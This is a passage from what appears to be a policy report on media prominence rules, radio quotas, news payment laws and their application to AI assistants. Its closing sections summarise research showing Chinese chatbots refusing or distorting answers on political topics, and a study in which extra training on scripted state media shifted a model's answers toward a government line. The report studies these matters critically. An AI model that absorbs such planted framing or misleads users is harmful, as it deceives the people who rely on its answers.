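The few countries that went further had to fill the gaps themselves, starting from different markets and media laws. Ireland gives prominence only to public service media, while Germany, France and Italy also give it to commercial broadcasters that meet certain criteria. Most countries concentrate on smart TVs, but Germany covers every device with a menu for choosing programmes, including the in-car systems of Audi, BMW and Tesla. Sweden's media regulator concluded in 2023 that prominence wasn't a problem and advised against new rules, to the dismay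 of the public broadcasters.

Some of this variation is sensible, since national legislators know better than the Commission which broadcasters matter in their country. But Article 7a also did not settle questions that have little to do with national culture, such as whether a streaming stick counts as a platform, and companies that sell the same device in 27 countries have good reason to complain.

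### France and Italy

France's duty covers only user interfaces that companies sell or lease to more than 150,000 users a year, or that more than three million people use each month. The first threshold counts new devices, so a manufacturer whose televisions suddenly sell well comes under the rule quickly. Britain's threshold of 700,000 counts devices in use, which take longer to accumulate.

French law accepts placement on the home screen, in recommendations, in search results or on the remote control. Italy requires devices to have a category called "Highlights" on the first level of the home page, with an icon that the media regulator has approved. The category must contain the icons of all general interest services in order of channel number, and users must be able to reach each service within two clicks.

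The Italian design avoids two disputes that are likely under Ofcom's code. Nobody has to negotiate the order of the apps, and the favoured services take up one place on the home page however many there are. However, the app order preserves old advantages on new devices, and viewers who never open "Highlights" won't see the services inside it.

In both countries the media regulator lists the services and companies concerned, issues guidelines, monitors compliance and can fine offenders. Clicks are easy to count, but recommendations and search results differ between viewers, and companies often treat their algorithms as confidential, so regulators depend heavily on what the companies tell them. The Brussels researchers list the effect of prominence rules as a question for future research, so the French and Italian rules aren't yet evidence that such duties change what people watch.

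### Why Flanders struggled to agree on a rule

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, copied Article 7a into its media law in 2021 and promised to add details later. From 2022 its public broadcaster, VRT, complained that people had trouble finding content on smart TVs and voice assistants. The regional government commissioned the Brussels researchers to find out what the industry wanted. They sent ten questions to 22 organisations, received 15 replies between February and June 2024, and held 16 interviews.

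The organisations answered on the record and knew that their answers would inform legislation, so the results are better evidence of bargaining positions than of viewers' needs. The researchers deliberately left viewers for a separate study.

All the broadcasters agreed that VRT served the general interest. Beyond that, each tended to define the term so that it qualified:

- VRT would have added certain programmes from commercial broadcasters.
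- The two big commercial broadcasters wanted their entire output on the list.
- Regional stations argued that their existing must-carry rights proved their importance. None of the three big broadcasters explicitly asked to include them.
- Some thematic channels wanted a list with themselves, VRT and the regional stations, but without the big commercial broadcasters.

The researchers concluded that self-interest was the main motive on all sides. A similar consultation about AI assistants would probably draw many more claimants, because every newspaper and news website could apply.

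Smart TV manufacturers and international streaming services opposed the rules or wanted as few as possible. They saw no evidence that their devices made domestic apps less visible, and they thought users should decide what appears on their screens. They also argued that it would cost too much to adapt devices to a small country with two main language communities, each with its own beneficiaries.

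The cost argument is convincing for physical buttons on a remote control but much weaker for software, since Samsung's own free channel service already differs by region. The appeal to users' wishes is also hard to take at face value, because the large manufacturers give their own paid services and content more visibility regardless of popularity. But the demand for evidence is fair, and so is the complaint about crowding. One respondent said "if everyone has prominence, ultimately no one has prominence", with Germany's long list in mind.

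Broadband TV News' *Must carry introduced for Flemish media apps* (2025) reported that, under a plan the Flemish government settled on in July 2025, VRT's app and those of other channels of "special impact" would have to come preinstalled on car dashboards as well as televisions from July 2026. The draft decree also bars manufacturers from charging for this placement. The likely beneficiaries included Streamz, a subscription service jointly owned by the companies behind the two big commercial broadcasters, so a preference justified by the general interest would also help to sell subscriptions.

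### Rules for companies based elsewhere

The European Commission objected to the Flemish plan, as it had to the French and Italian rules. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, an online service that obeys the law of the member state where it is established may operate throughout the EU. This country-of-origin principle spares companies from having to comply with 27 sets of rules. The Commission argued that prominence duties for platforms based in other member states breach the principle. It added that they conflict with the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, which fully harmonises the rules in its field.

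Under the E-Commerce Directive, a member state can restrict a particular foreign service on certain grounds, but media pluralism isn't one of them. The directive also states, however, that it doesn't affect national measures to promote cultural and linguistic diversity and defend pluralism, as long as these respect EU law. In Amazon v France, decided in December 2025, the Court of Justice held that an identical clause in another directive could justify a French rule that adds three euros to the delivery price of books from foreign websites. Flanders has cited the ruling in defence of its plan.

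The ruling helps Flanders but doesn't settle the matter, because a delivery charge is quite different from a duty to redesign a home screen. The Commission's position also looks inconsistent, since it did not contest Germany's prominence rules, which also cover foreign companies.

National rules must also be proportionate, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. Ledger infers that only platforms that many people use to reach media content should have such duties. The EU's separate provision on must-carry rules for cable and similar networks covers proportionality in more detail. A state must define its aim clearly, show that the duty is necessary, apply it transparently and review it at least every five years, although five years would be far too long for AI assistants.

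### What the Media Freedom Act adds

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, binds companies and governments without the need for national legislation. Article 3 requires member states to respect people's right to receive a plurality of editorially independent media. It isn't clear whether a citizen could rely on this right in court.

From 2027, Article 20 will give users a right to change the default settings of devices and interfaces that manage access to programmes, such as smart TVs and car audio systems. These devices and interfaces must also clearly display the visual identity of each media provider. A prominence rule can coexist with this right if the required position is only a default that viewers can change. One Flemish television distributor suggested encouraging people to use Article 20. That would respect everyone's choices, but many viewers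 might never use the right, just as many American cable customers never used their aerial switches.

Article 20 may well apply to a voice assistant that lets people choose among channels or radio stations. It probably doesn't apply to a chatbot's written answer about a tax reform, because the definition concerns access to services that provide programmes. Users who want a chatbot to prefer a particular newspaper therefore still depend on the settings the company offers.

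Article 18 gives media outlets some protection on very large online platforms, a legal category that includes Facebook and YouTube. An outlet declares to the platform that it is open about its ownership, editorially independent and subject to regulation or self-regulation, and that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review. Before suspending the outlet's content or restricting its visibility for breaking platform rules, the platform normally has to give the outlet 24 hours to respond.

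Because outlets declare their own status, no government has to draw up a list of trusted media. That removes one opportunity for favouritism, though a dishonest outlet can make the same declaration. Few outlets have used the privilege so far, perhaps because the Commission issued its guidelines only in February 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission or a national regulator would enforce the privilege. Article 18 only delays a penalty and does not entitle any outlet to a prominent position.

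Article 18's protection doesn't extend to ChatGPT, because it covers only very large platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026).

### The delayed revision and AI assistants

As of December 2026, there is no draft of a revised Audiovisual Media Services Directive. The Commission consulted the public from February to May and planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter. On 23 November it postponed the revision to the first quarter of 2027, according to Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026). The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, and member states must write it into their own laws, so any new duties are probably years away.

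In the consultation, the Commission asked whether general interest services are visible enough on smart TVs and video-sharing platforms. It also asked whether radio, podcasts and the press need prominence rules, and whether prominence should extend to recommendations and news feeds. Of these changes, extending the rules to the press would matter most for AI assistants, because Article 7a covers only audiovisual services and assistants rely heavily on written articles.

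No EU law currently gives any media service a right to appear in an AI answer. Ledger explains that chatbots don't easily fit the Digital Services Act's definition of an online platform, which requires a service to host content. Two months after that paper, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which partly fills the gap. Such a service must assess and reduce the risks it creates for fundamental rights, including media freedom and pluralism, so OpenAI might have to examine whether ChatGPT relies on too few news sources. But the company carries out the assessment itself and has considerable freedom to choose the remedy. As of June, the Commission had never investigated a risk to media pluralism under these provisions.

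Ledger would avoid technical definitions and regulate any service through which a significant number of people reach media content. This seems wise, given how quickly the technology changes. The drafters would still have to decide whether people "reach" an article when they read only an assistant's summary of it. If that doesn't count, the definition would miss the most common way assistants use journalism.

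### What broadcasters want from AI companies

The EBU wants the revised directive to cover AI explicitly. In *It's time to get prominence right*, its director general, Curran (2026), called for binding rules with meaningful penalties. Curran argued that EBU members' apps should be among the most visible on the first screen of televisions and car dashboards, one click away, without members having to pay the platform. In recommendations and search, platforms should actively bring members' content to users' attention. In AI assistants, the content should be "cited, attributed and linked back".

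The demand concerning AI assistants is more modest than the others. A broadcaster would have a right to a place on the television screen, but an assistant would have to credit it only after using its work. An assistant that never consulted VRT could therefore comply. This would be an attribution duty, like the source links that the German states are considering, and it would be easier to justify than a prominence rule. If it protected every publisher, no official would have to select beneficiaries. Like any duty about sources, though, it would not affect answers that come from training alone.

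Curran also wants platforms to use members' content only with the members' consent, which is hard to combine with a prominence rule. A broadcaster that withholds its news from an assistant can't expect the assistant to feature it. The UK avoids this conflict for television by obliging designated broadcasters to offer their apps to the platforms that must carry them. Similar mutual obligations for AI would give assistants a reliable supply of news, but broadcasters could no longer threaten to withdraw their content when negotiating payment.

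The evidence in the speech supports some of these demands better than others. Curran cites a 2025 survey in which 7% of online news consumers used AI assistants for news, rising to 15% of those under 25. These shares are probably higher now, but they don't show that assistants neglect public broadcasters. Curran also finds that the combined revenue of the ten largest technology and device companies in 2024 was 48 times the total funding of Europe's public service media. This suggests very unequal bargaining power, although much of that revenue comes from phones and other products unrelated to news.

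European broadcasters are also trying to use competition law. Cineuropa's *European broadcasters urge the EU to tighten Big Tech rules* reports that they have asked the Commission to apply its toughest digital competition rules, those in the Digital Markets Act, to smart TV systems and virtual assistants. The Act requires the largest app stores, search engines and social networks to give businesses access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Designation alone might not give broadcasters what they want, because YouTube is already subject to the Act but, as a video-sharing platform, has no such access duty, which Ledger finds strange. Virtual assistants could end up in the same position unless the EU also extended the list of services that owe fair access.

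Some of the device makers' objections would be weaker if the EU applied prominence rules to assistants. An AI company would not have to redesign remote controls, and it could add a row of links for one country without changing any hardware. The objection about evidence would remain, and so would the one about fragmentation, which an international streaming service raised in Flanders. A company that offers one assistant across the EU might have to apply a different list of favoured sources in each member state.

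### National lists and foreign regulators

Ledger proposes a compromise between national media policy and the single market. The EU would decide what kinds of platform the rules cover, each member state would choose the services that deserve prominence there, and the regulator in the platform's home country would enforce that choice. If this regulator failed to act, a procedure with strict deadlines would follow. The Italian and British media regulators, the broadcasting group MediaForEurope and TikTok supported or contributed to the project. Their interests differ enough that the paper is unlikely to favour only one side.

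Broadcasters want more national control. VRT International's *If audiences can't find us, they can't choose us* proposes making prominence mandatory and letting a member state enforce its own rules against foreign services. VRT has reason to worry about relying on another country's regulator, because an Irish official has little incentive to check whether Flemish apps appear on Flemish televisions. Under Ledger's plan, the same official might also have to enforce a list that another government had filled with outlets friendly to it.

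National lists would be harder to apply to assistants than to televisions, which stay in one country. Suppose someone in Brussels asks in French about pension reform in France. The assistant could choose a list based on the user's location, the language of the question or its subject, and each could lead to different broadcasters. Location would be the easiest to verify, but it would favour Belgian sources on a question that French ones probably cover better.

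## Canada and France: content quotas and news payments

Most prominence rules let a regulator check where an app appears, but not how much of its content people see. A content quota sets a required amount. Canada and France have imposed quotas on radio stations for decades, and French officials have recorded in some detail how stations got around them. More recently, Canada has also required streaming services to make Canadian programmes easy to find and large online platforms to pay for news.

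### How a song qualifies

Canada's radio quota dates from 1971. Under the long-standing rules, at least 35% of the popular music on a commercial station must be Canadian, and French-language stations must play mostly songs in French. A song counts as Canadian if it meets two of four conditions: a Canadian composed the music, a Canadian wrote the lyrics, the main performer is Canadian, or it was performed in Canada. In 1991 most of an album by Bryan Adams, one of the country's biggest stars, failed this test because he had written the songs with a foreign producer. The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), later relaxed the rule for such collaborations.

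France bases its quota on language instead. Under a 1994 law, 40% of the songs that private stations play have had to be in French since 1996, and at least half of those must be from new talent or new releases. Some stations had previously played as little as 5%, according to *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones*, a review by two members of parliament (Provendier and Victory, 2019). Lawmakers also wanted to help French artists and producers, and European law allowed them to use language as a criterion for this. In return, the stations get free frequencies from the state, an exchange similar to the British "compact".

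The definitions are precise enough for a computer to apply. A song is French if more than half of its words are in French or a regional language, so a few extra words can decide whether it qualifies, and some famous artists know this. A "new talent" is anyone who has not earned two gold discs, so an unsuccessful singer can remain one for life. Two stars who record together can also count as a new talent, and Provendier and Victory suspect this explains some unexpected duets.

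As with Germany's public value list, officials who use countable criteria don't have to judge quality, but they end up rewarding whatever the criteria measure. If an AI assistant had to draw a fixed share of its sources from "local" or "original" reporting, publishers would soon learn the minimum amount of each they needed to qualify.

### Off-peak hours and the same ten songs

The easiest way to comply only technically is to play the required songs when few people are listening. Canadian stations became known for doing this, and the CRTC responded by applying the 35% minimum separately to weekday daytime hours. In France, some stations broadcast sixty French songs in a single early-morning block. French regulators now count only songs played between 6:30 a.m. and 10:30 p.m. on weekdays, with a later start at weekends. According to Vie-publique.fr, they also raised the time a song must play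 to count from one minute to two, except for shorter songs played in full.

Repetition was harder to stop because it happened in normal listening hours. A 2014 report for the culture ministry found that most commercial stations filled the bulk of their French quota with about ten songs, and that some filled 75% of it that way. Fifty songs made up half of the airplay of new French-language releases across French radio in 2013, according to Féron's *Question écrite n° 55287*.

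The quota was only one cause of the repetition. During the 1990s, stations adopted narrower formats aimed at particular audiences, and an early-2000s report on Vie-publique.fr links these formats to shorter playlists and more repetition. Listeners also tend to like songs they recognise. But stations repeated French songs more often than foreign ones, which suggests the quota contributed. A station that needs 40% French music and finds few French songs that suit its format will play those few repeatedly.

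An assistant could meet a quota for public service sources in much the same ways. It could cite one broadcaster's most general article in thousands of answers, or put the required links mainly in answers to rarely asked questions. The second trick would fail if the regulator weighted each citation by how many people saw it. France's national music centre (CNM) already uses a similar method in its yearly study of 65 stations, weighting each play by the station's audience in that quarter of an hour (*Diversité musicale Radio*, 2025). Weighting wouldn't stop the first trick, though, because a heavily repeated source can reach a large audience.

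Quotas at least make violations easy to establish. In June 2026 the French media regulator, Arcom, gave the Paris station Voltage a formal notice because French-language songs had made up 28.8% of its output over three months, below the required 35% (Puremédias' *L'Arcom met en demeure la radio Voltage* (2026)). Voltage had already ignored several reminders, but the notice carried no fine. About 1,000 stations have such obligations, too many for Arcom to check them all.

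### France's cap on repetition

In 2016 France changed what counts towards the quota. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale specified that when a station's ten most-played French songs make up more than half of its French-language plays in a month, the excess no longer counts.

Suppose a station plays 2,500 songs in a month and 1,000 are in French, so it appears to meet the 40% quota. If its top ten French songs account for 700 of those plays, they exceed the limit of 500 by 200. Only 800 French plays then count, which lowers the station's share to 32%. It can keep playing its hits, but it has to add other French songs to meet the quota.

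The cap achieved its direct aim. The regulator compared four major stations before and after the change and found that the number of different French songs had risen by 23% to 46% and very heavy repetition had almost disappeared. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, but the cap acts so directly on playlists that it is probably the main cause.

Provendier and Victory report that 46 of the 100 most-played songs were in French in the first half of 2019, up from 33 in 2015, but the number of French-language artists in the top ten fell from three to two. The cap was meant to help French music, but it made it slightly harder for a French song to reach the top ten, because it applies only to French songs and stations could still repeat foreign hits as often as they liked.

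The official figures also conflict. In its reply to Larive, in *Quotas Radio France*, the culture ministry counted 27 French songs in the top 100 in 2015 and 41 in 2020, across 42 stations. It described the 2020 figure as 41.4% higher than the year before, which implies 29 songs in 2019. The ministry credited the cap, which is doubtful because, by its own count, almost all of the increase came in 2020, four years after the reform. That was the first year of the pandemic, when the public broadcaster was deliberately playing more French music to support artists who couldn't perform.

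It is even less clear whether quotas increase sales. French-language artists made 15 of the 20 best-selling albums of 2014, two decades after the quota law. There was plenty of demand for their music, but we can't tell from this figure what people would have bought without the law. Provendier and Victory asked for a proper study of whether quotas cause French songs to succeed. They found broad support for the quotas, even among radio companies, which objected mainly to the cap. They also reported that some stations had encouraged French production in genres where there had been none.

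They also found that music stations were replacing songs with talk at peak times. The quota is a percentage of songs, so a station that plays fewer songs needs fewer French ones. Commercial stations blamed the cap for the shift to talk, though competition from streaming could explain the shift equally well. In July 2026 Arcom and the music centre declined to propose changes and left the matter to industry talks (Burnod (2026), in *Arcom / CNM*).

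### The European share of streaming catalogues

The EU directive that permits national prominence rules for general interest media also sets a quota for streaming services. Since a 2018 revision, it has required services to make European works at least 30% of their on-demand catalogues and to give those works prominence. Small services are exempt. The European Commission's guidelines calculate the share by number of titles and treat one season of a series as one title, so a cheap documentary counts as much as an expensive ten-part drama. British productions still qualify after Brexit because the definition of European works extends beyond the EU.

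When 40% of the songs on radio must meet a quota, they make up roughly 40% of what a regular listener hears, but the share of titles in a video catalogue doesn't determine what subscribers watch. A service with 10,000 titles could meet the 30% minimum by licensing 3,000 old European films and placing them where few subscribers scroll, while nearly everyone watched American series. The separate prominence duty is supposed to prevent this, but it sets no numerical target. For an assistant, the equivalent of a catalogue quota would be a rule about which websites its search tool can reach, and the company could comply without the assistant citing any of them.

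### Canada's discoverability duty

Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 brought services such as Netflix and Spotify under broadcasting law. These services "shall clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages (quoted in Karadeglija, 2026, *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes*). Their search and menu functions must produce results that let people discover this programming. The CRTC, the broadcasting regulator, may set conditions for this but may not order a company to use a particular algorithm.

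Under the framework the CRTC (2026) published in May 2026, content is discoverable if audiences can find and see it even when they aren't looking for it, so the duty concerns defaults. The CRTC expects Canadian material to appear in general recommendations and playlists, not only in a special Canadian section. It also expects each platform to treat Canadian services at least as well as comparable foreign ones and to present their content fairly alongside its own.

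Under the framework, each company will propose its own commitments, starting with a measurement of what its users currently see and watch. The CRTC will then turn these commitments into binding conditions, and it expects to review the whole system once it has three years of data. The framework contains no percentages. The CRTC called industry-wide targets "premature" because there is no accepted way to measure visibility on different platforms. Many services also can't tell which of their programmes are officially Canadian, since no trusted database links a programme's international identification number to its certification.

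This order of work seems sensible given that French lawmakers chose a percentage first and then spent two decades correcting how stations met it. It also gives the companies a good deal of influence over the standard the CRTC will judge them by. Foreign services opposed detailed rules and told the regulator that they already promote Canadian content. Canada's private broadcasters, represented by the CAB (2025), wanted measurable commitments from foreign streamers and simpler rules for their own radio stations.

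American pressure has delayed parts of the law. In a companion decision, the CRTC (2026) required larger streaming services to spend 15% of their Canadian revenue on Canadian programming, compared with 25% for Canadian broadcasters. The government soon announced that it would direct the CRTC to reverse the requirement and offered C$600 million a year of public money instead. In October it was still drafting the direction, while MPs from the governing party promised that streamers would have to pay something (Legree, 2026, *Liberal MPs promise streamers will still have to fund Cancon*).

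Canada's discoverability rules have survived so far. Karadeglija (2026) reported in August, in *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*, that the dispute had helped end trade talks with the United States and that the CRTC would proceed anyway. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the American demands would have limited Canada's ability to protect its culture, including the French language. Unifor (2026), a union that represents media workers, welcomed the CRTC's decision. The CRTC must still hold proceedings to set each company's conditions, so evidence of how the rules affect what Canadians watch is unlikely before about 2030.

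The duty probably doesn't apply to a chatbot's written answers, because Canadian broadcasting law excludes material that is mostly text. It is less clear whether the duty applies to an assistant that recommends films or plays music.

### Why Meta could walk away

The Online News Act, also passed in 2023, requires dominant platforms to bargain with news publishers over payment, with arbitration if they can't agree. The duty applies to platforms that make news available, even if they only link to articles. Meta responded that summer by blocking news for Canadian users of Facebook and Instagram, so the duty no longer applied to it.

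Google kept news in its search results and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which a collective distributes among publishers. In return, it doesn't have to bargain with each publisher individually. Google and Meta most likely responded differently to the same law because Google needs news more. A search engine would be noticeably worse if it couldn't find newspaper articles, whereas people open Instagram mostly for other things.

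A payment triggered by carrying news works like a tax on carrying it, and a company will stop if the tax exceeds the value of the news. Under cable must-carry in the United States, an operator could avoid the duty only by leaving the cable business. Canada's streaming rules are closer to must-carry, because Netflix can't escape them by dropping the Canadian programmes that the law requires it to offer. An AI company that owed money for each newspaper it cited would have the same incentive as Meta to use fewer of them.

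France used competition law to limit withdrawal. When it gave publishers a right to payment for extracts in 2019, Google stopped showing extracts from publishers that wouldn't license them for free. The competition authority treated this as a probable abuse of Google's dominant position and ordered it to negotiate in good faith. That remedy depends on dominance, so it would be of little use against a company with several strong rivals. Satellifacts' *PPL Droits voisins* (2026) reports that the French parliament passed another law on 19 November 2026 to make the payment right more effective.

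In December 2024, Australia's government proposed a different approach. Large platforms would owe a charge whether or not they carried news, so they could not avoid it by removing news. They could reduce the charge by making deals with publishers.

### What the news block did to Canadian outlets

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, tracked the social media accounts of Canadian news outlets before and after the block. A year later, the outlets' engagement on Facebook and Instagram, meaning likes, comments and shares, had fallen by 85%. Other platforms didn't make up for the loss, so total engagement across social media was down by 43%. About 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media altogether. Many Canadians hadn't noticed the block.

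The large drop on Meta's own platforms is almost a direct result of the block. The fall across all platforms is more informative, because it shows that readers didn't simply follow the outlets elsewhere. Engagement is an imperfect measure of readership, though, since an outlet can lose most of its likes and keep most of its readers. The local outlets that went silent are probably the clearest loss, since many small ones had relied on Facebook to reach their communities.

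Some publishers also lost money overall. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, Geist (2026), a law professor and longstanding critic of the Act, cites an auditor's report on the first year of Google's payments. Some recipients told the auditor that they had "made more money before the removal of news on some social media platforms". Geist adds that C$60 million was paid out before anyone had verified any claims, and that there have since been efforts to recover invalid payments. Both points weaken the case for the law, although the slow checks are an administrative fault that Canada could fix without abandoning the policy.

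### The defenders' case

The Act's supporters can point to the C$100 million a year from Google, which publishers would otherwise have had to negotiate for one by one. They can also argue that Meta, not Parliament, removed the news, and that governments would never regulate powerful companies if a threat to withdraw were enough to stop them. This is a fair argument about who is to blame, but it doesn't help a local newspaper whose readers were on Facebook. Legislators could also have foreseen the outcome, because Meta had briefly blocked news in Australia in 2021 over a similar law.

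In November 2026 Meta said news was "very likely" to return to its Canadian platforms (MobileSyrup, *Meta says news 'very likely' to return to its platforms in Canada*, 2026). The terms are in dispute. The blogger howardalaw writes in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) that the rumoured deal would exempt Meta from the Act without any payment for links. Meta would instead seek licences to use selected Canadian publishers' work in its AI products. The culture minister, Marc Miller, has refused to discuss any talks (Global News, *Talks with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal, Miller says*). The publishers' association said in August that it saw "zero evidence" of a retreat from the law (Legree, *News Media Canada sees 'zero evidence' of shift*, 2026).

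A deal on those terms would reward Meta for holding out. Publishers would regain an audience on Facebook, but Meta would choose which of them to pay for AI use and largely set the price, which is the imbalance the Act was meant to correct. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter to Miller dated 2 December, opposes an exemption. Supporters of the Act also dispute that Meta has left the news business. howardalaw writes that Meta lets minor outlets post stories from the Canadian Press news agency every day, and that a legal challenge over this had been with the CRTC for 290 days.

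howardalaw, who is sympathetic to the law's aims, nevertheless thinks its model is becoming obsolete. The Act is built around links, and Google is replacing lists of links with AI summaries. Its agreement with Canada expires in 2029, by which time it could argue that links have lost most of their value. A committee of MPs has recommended that the government consider updating the Act to deal with AI's effects on news media. If Parliament does so, it will have to decide whether a company owes money when its assistant cites an article, when it uses the article without citing it, or simply because it operates a large assistant in Canada. Only under the last option would dropping the news leave the bill unchanged.

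## China and Russia: promotion of state-approved content

Chinese law requires online services to promote a set of political values, and a 2016 Russian law in effect reserved the top of the country's main news page for outlets registered with the state. Canadian law, by contrast, requires streaming services to promote Canadian programmes whatever opinions they contain. China and Russia use legal techniques that also appear in democratic prominence laws, but China has gone further than any democracy in regulating how AI assistants word their answers.

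### Mainstream values on the front page

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover personalised feeds, rankings, search filters and algorithms that generate content, according to DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

The prominence rule in Article 11 requires services to present information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in hot search terms, topic lists and pop-up windows, and to have a way for staff to intervene manually. Earlier Chinese rules already covered recommendation lists, trending topics and push notifications, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'*. A democratic regulator might well choose the same places, because people see them before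 asking for anything.

But Article 11 names no services, so a Chinese company has to guess what officials will consider mainstream, and the safest guess is usually whatever state media are publishing. A television manufacturer, by contrast, can check whether it follows Ofcom's code by counting tiles.

Article 13 requires news services to hold a permit and to distribute only news from organisations within a scope that the state sets. The rules cover generative algorithms, so it seems to apply to AI assistants that offer a news service. Unlike a must-carry rule, which requires a distributor to include certain outlets, Article 13 requires the distributor to exclude every outlet outside the state's scope.

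Other articles resemble EU and German rules. Users must be able to switch off algorithmic recommendations. Companies must publish the basic principles of their algorithms and may not use them to restrict other providers unreasonably. Article 14 bans companies from manipulating search rankings or hot search lists to influence public opinion. Under Article 11, however, the state can still require companies to interfere with the lists for its own purposes, so the lists don't have to reflect only what people search for.

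Services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The fine for not filing is at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large company. The regulator can also suspend a service's updates, which is a much stronger threat.

### How regulators test a chatbot's answers

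China's interim measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, directly regulate the content of AI answers. Article 4 requires providers to adhere to "core socialist values" and prohibits them from inciting subversion of state power, according to the translation that the law firm Sidley published as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Pan and Xu note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the measures also prohibit content that harms the nation's image. A service that can influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before its public release.

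Pan and Xu cite official figures showing that 238 services completed this filing in 2024. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered with local offices because they run on a model that had already been filed. Each must display the model's name and number.

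A national standard, in force since November 2025, sets out what companies should do to prepare. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, lists these steps among others:

- Training data: the company samples each source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use that source.
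- Keywords: the company keeps a list of at least 10,000 terms and updates it every week.
- Test questions: the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers, before any filtering, must be free of all 31.
- Refusals: the company writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse.

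The last of these question banks matters most for framing because it must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A model fails the test if it refuses to discuss these subjects or if its answers harm the national image, so the company has to train it to give an acceptable account.

Asking an AI many questions and setting a pass rate is a practical way to regulate framing, because it allows for variation in the answers. A democratic regulator could copy this method, but someone would still have to decide which answers pass, and in China the criteria are openly political.

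It is less clear how strictly the CAC applies the standard. CSET doubts that the more demanding parts are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, so it probably demands little that they considered impossible. However, Pan and Xu describe a CAC campaign from April to July 2025 in which companies tightened their filters for politically sensitive content and one, BaiChuan, stopped using questionable data sources. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down services that haven't filed, and that app stores must check compliance before listing a service. The rules affect many people, since China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025 (Cao, 2026).

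### What Chinese chatbots refuse to answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases in 100 separate conversations each. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

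When DeepSeek did answer, its answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. BaiChuan's rate of about 8% was no worse than the foreign models', perhaps because it refused so many questions.

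The refusals could come from training data as well as from the companies' filters. Censorship removes events from the Chinese web, so a model trained on that text may have less information about them. Pan and Xu checked this by asking the same questions in English. Refusals fell, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models behaved much more like the foreign ones, which suggests that they weren't just technically weaker. Regulation is the most likely explanation, although this comparison can't prove it. The version of ChatGLM in the study predates the 2023 measures and refused least, which is consistent with this explanation, but its academic origins might also account for its fewer refusals.

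The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes such a change in models that process images as well as text. Messing, a political scientist who compared nine current models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Such an answer is arguably worse for users than a refusal, because with a refusal they can at least tell that something is missing.

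### State media in the training data of foreign models

A government can also influence assistants it doesn't regulate, because companies train them on text from the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) reports six studies of this influence, five of them about China.

Researchers compared the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, with newspaper articles scripted by the government and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. More than 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this material, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or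 news sites, so an AI company couldn't remove most of the material by blocking those sites.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers gave the companies' models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included the text.

To test whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web pages also made its answers more favourable, but by less. This is the best causal evidence in the paper, because the researchers controlled the extra training text. The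 effect may be smaller in commercial models, which are trained on the same material mixed with far more text from elsewhere.

The commercial models did show the expected pattern. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and asked nine assistants which answer in each pair was more favourable to China's government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

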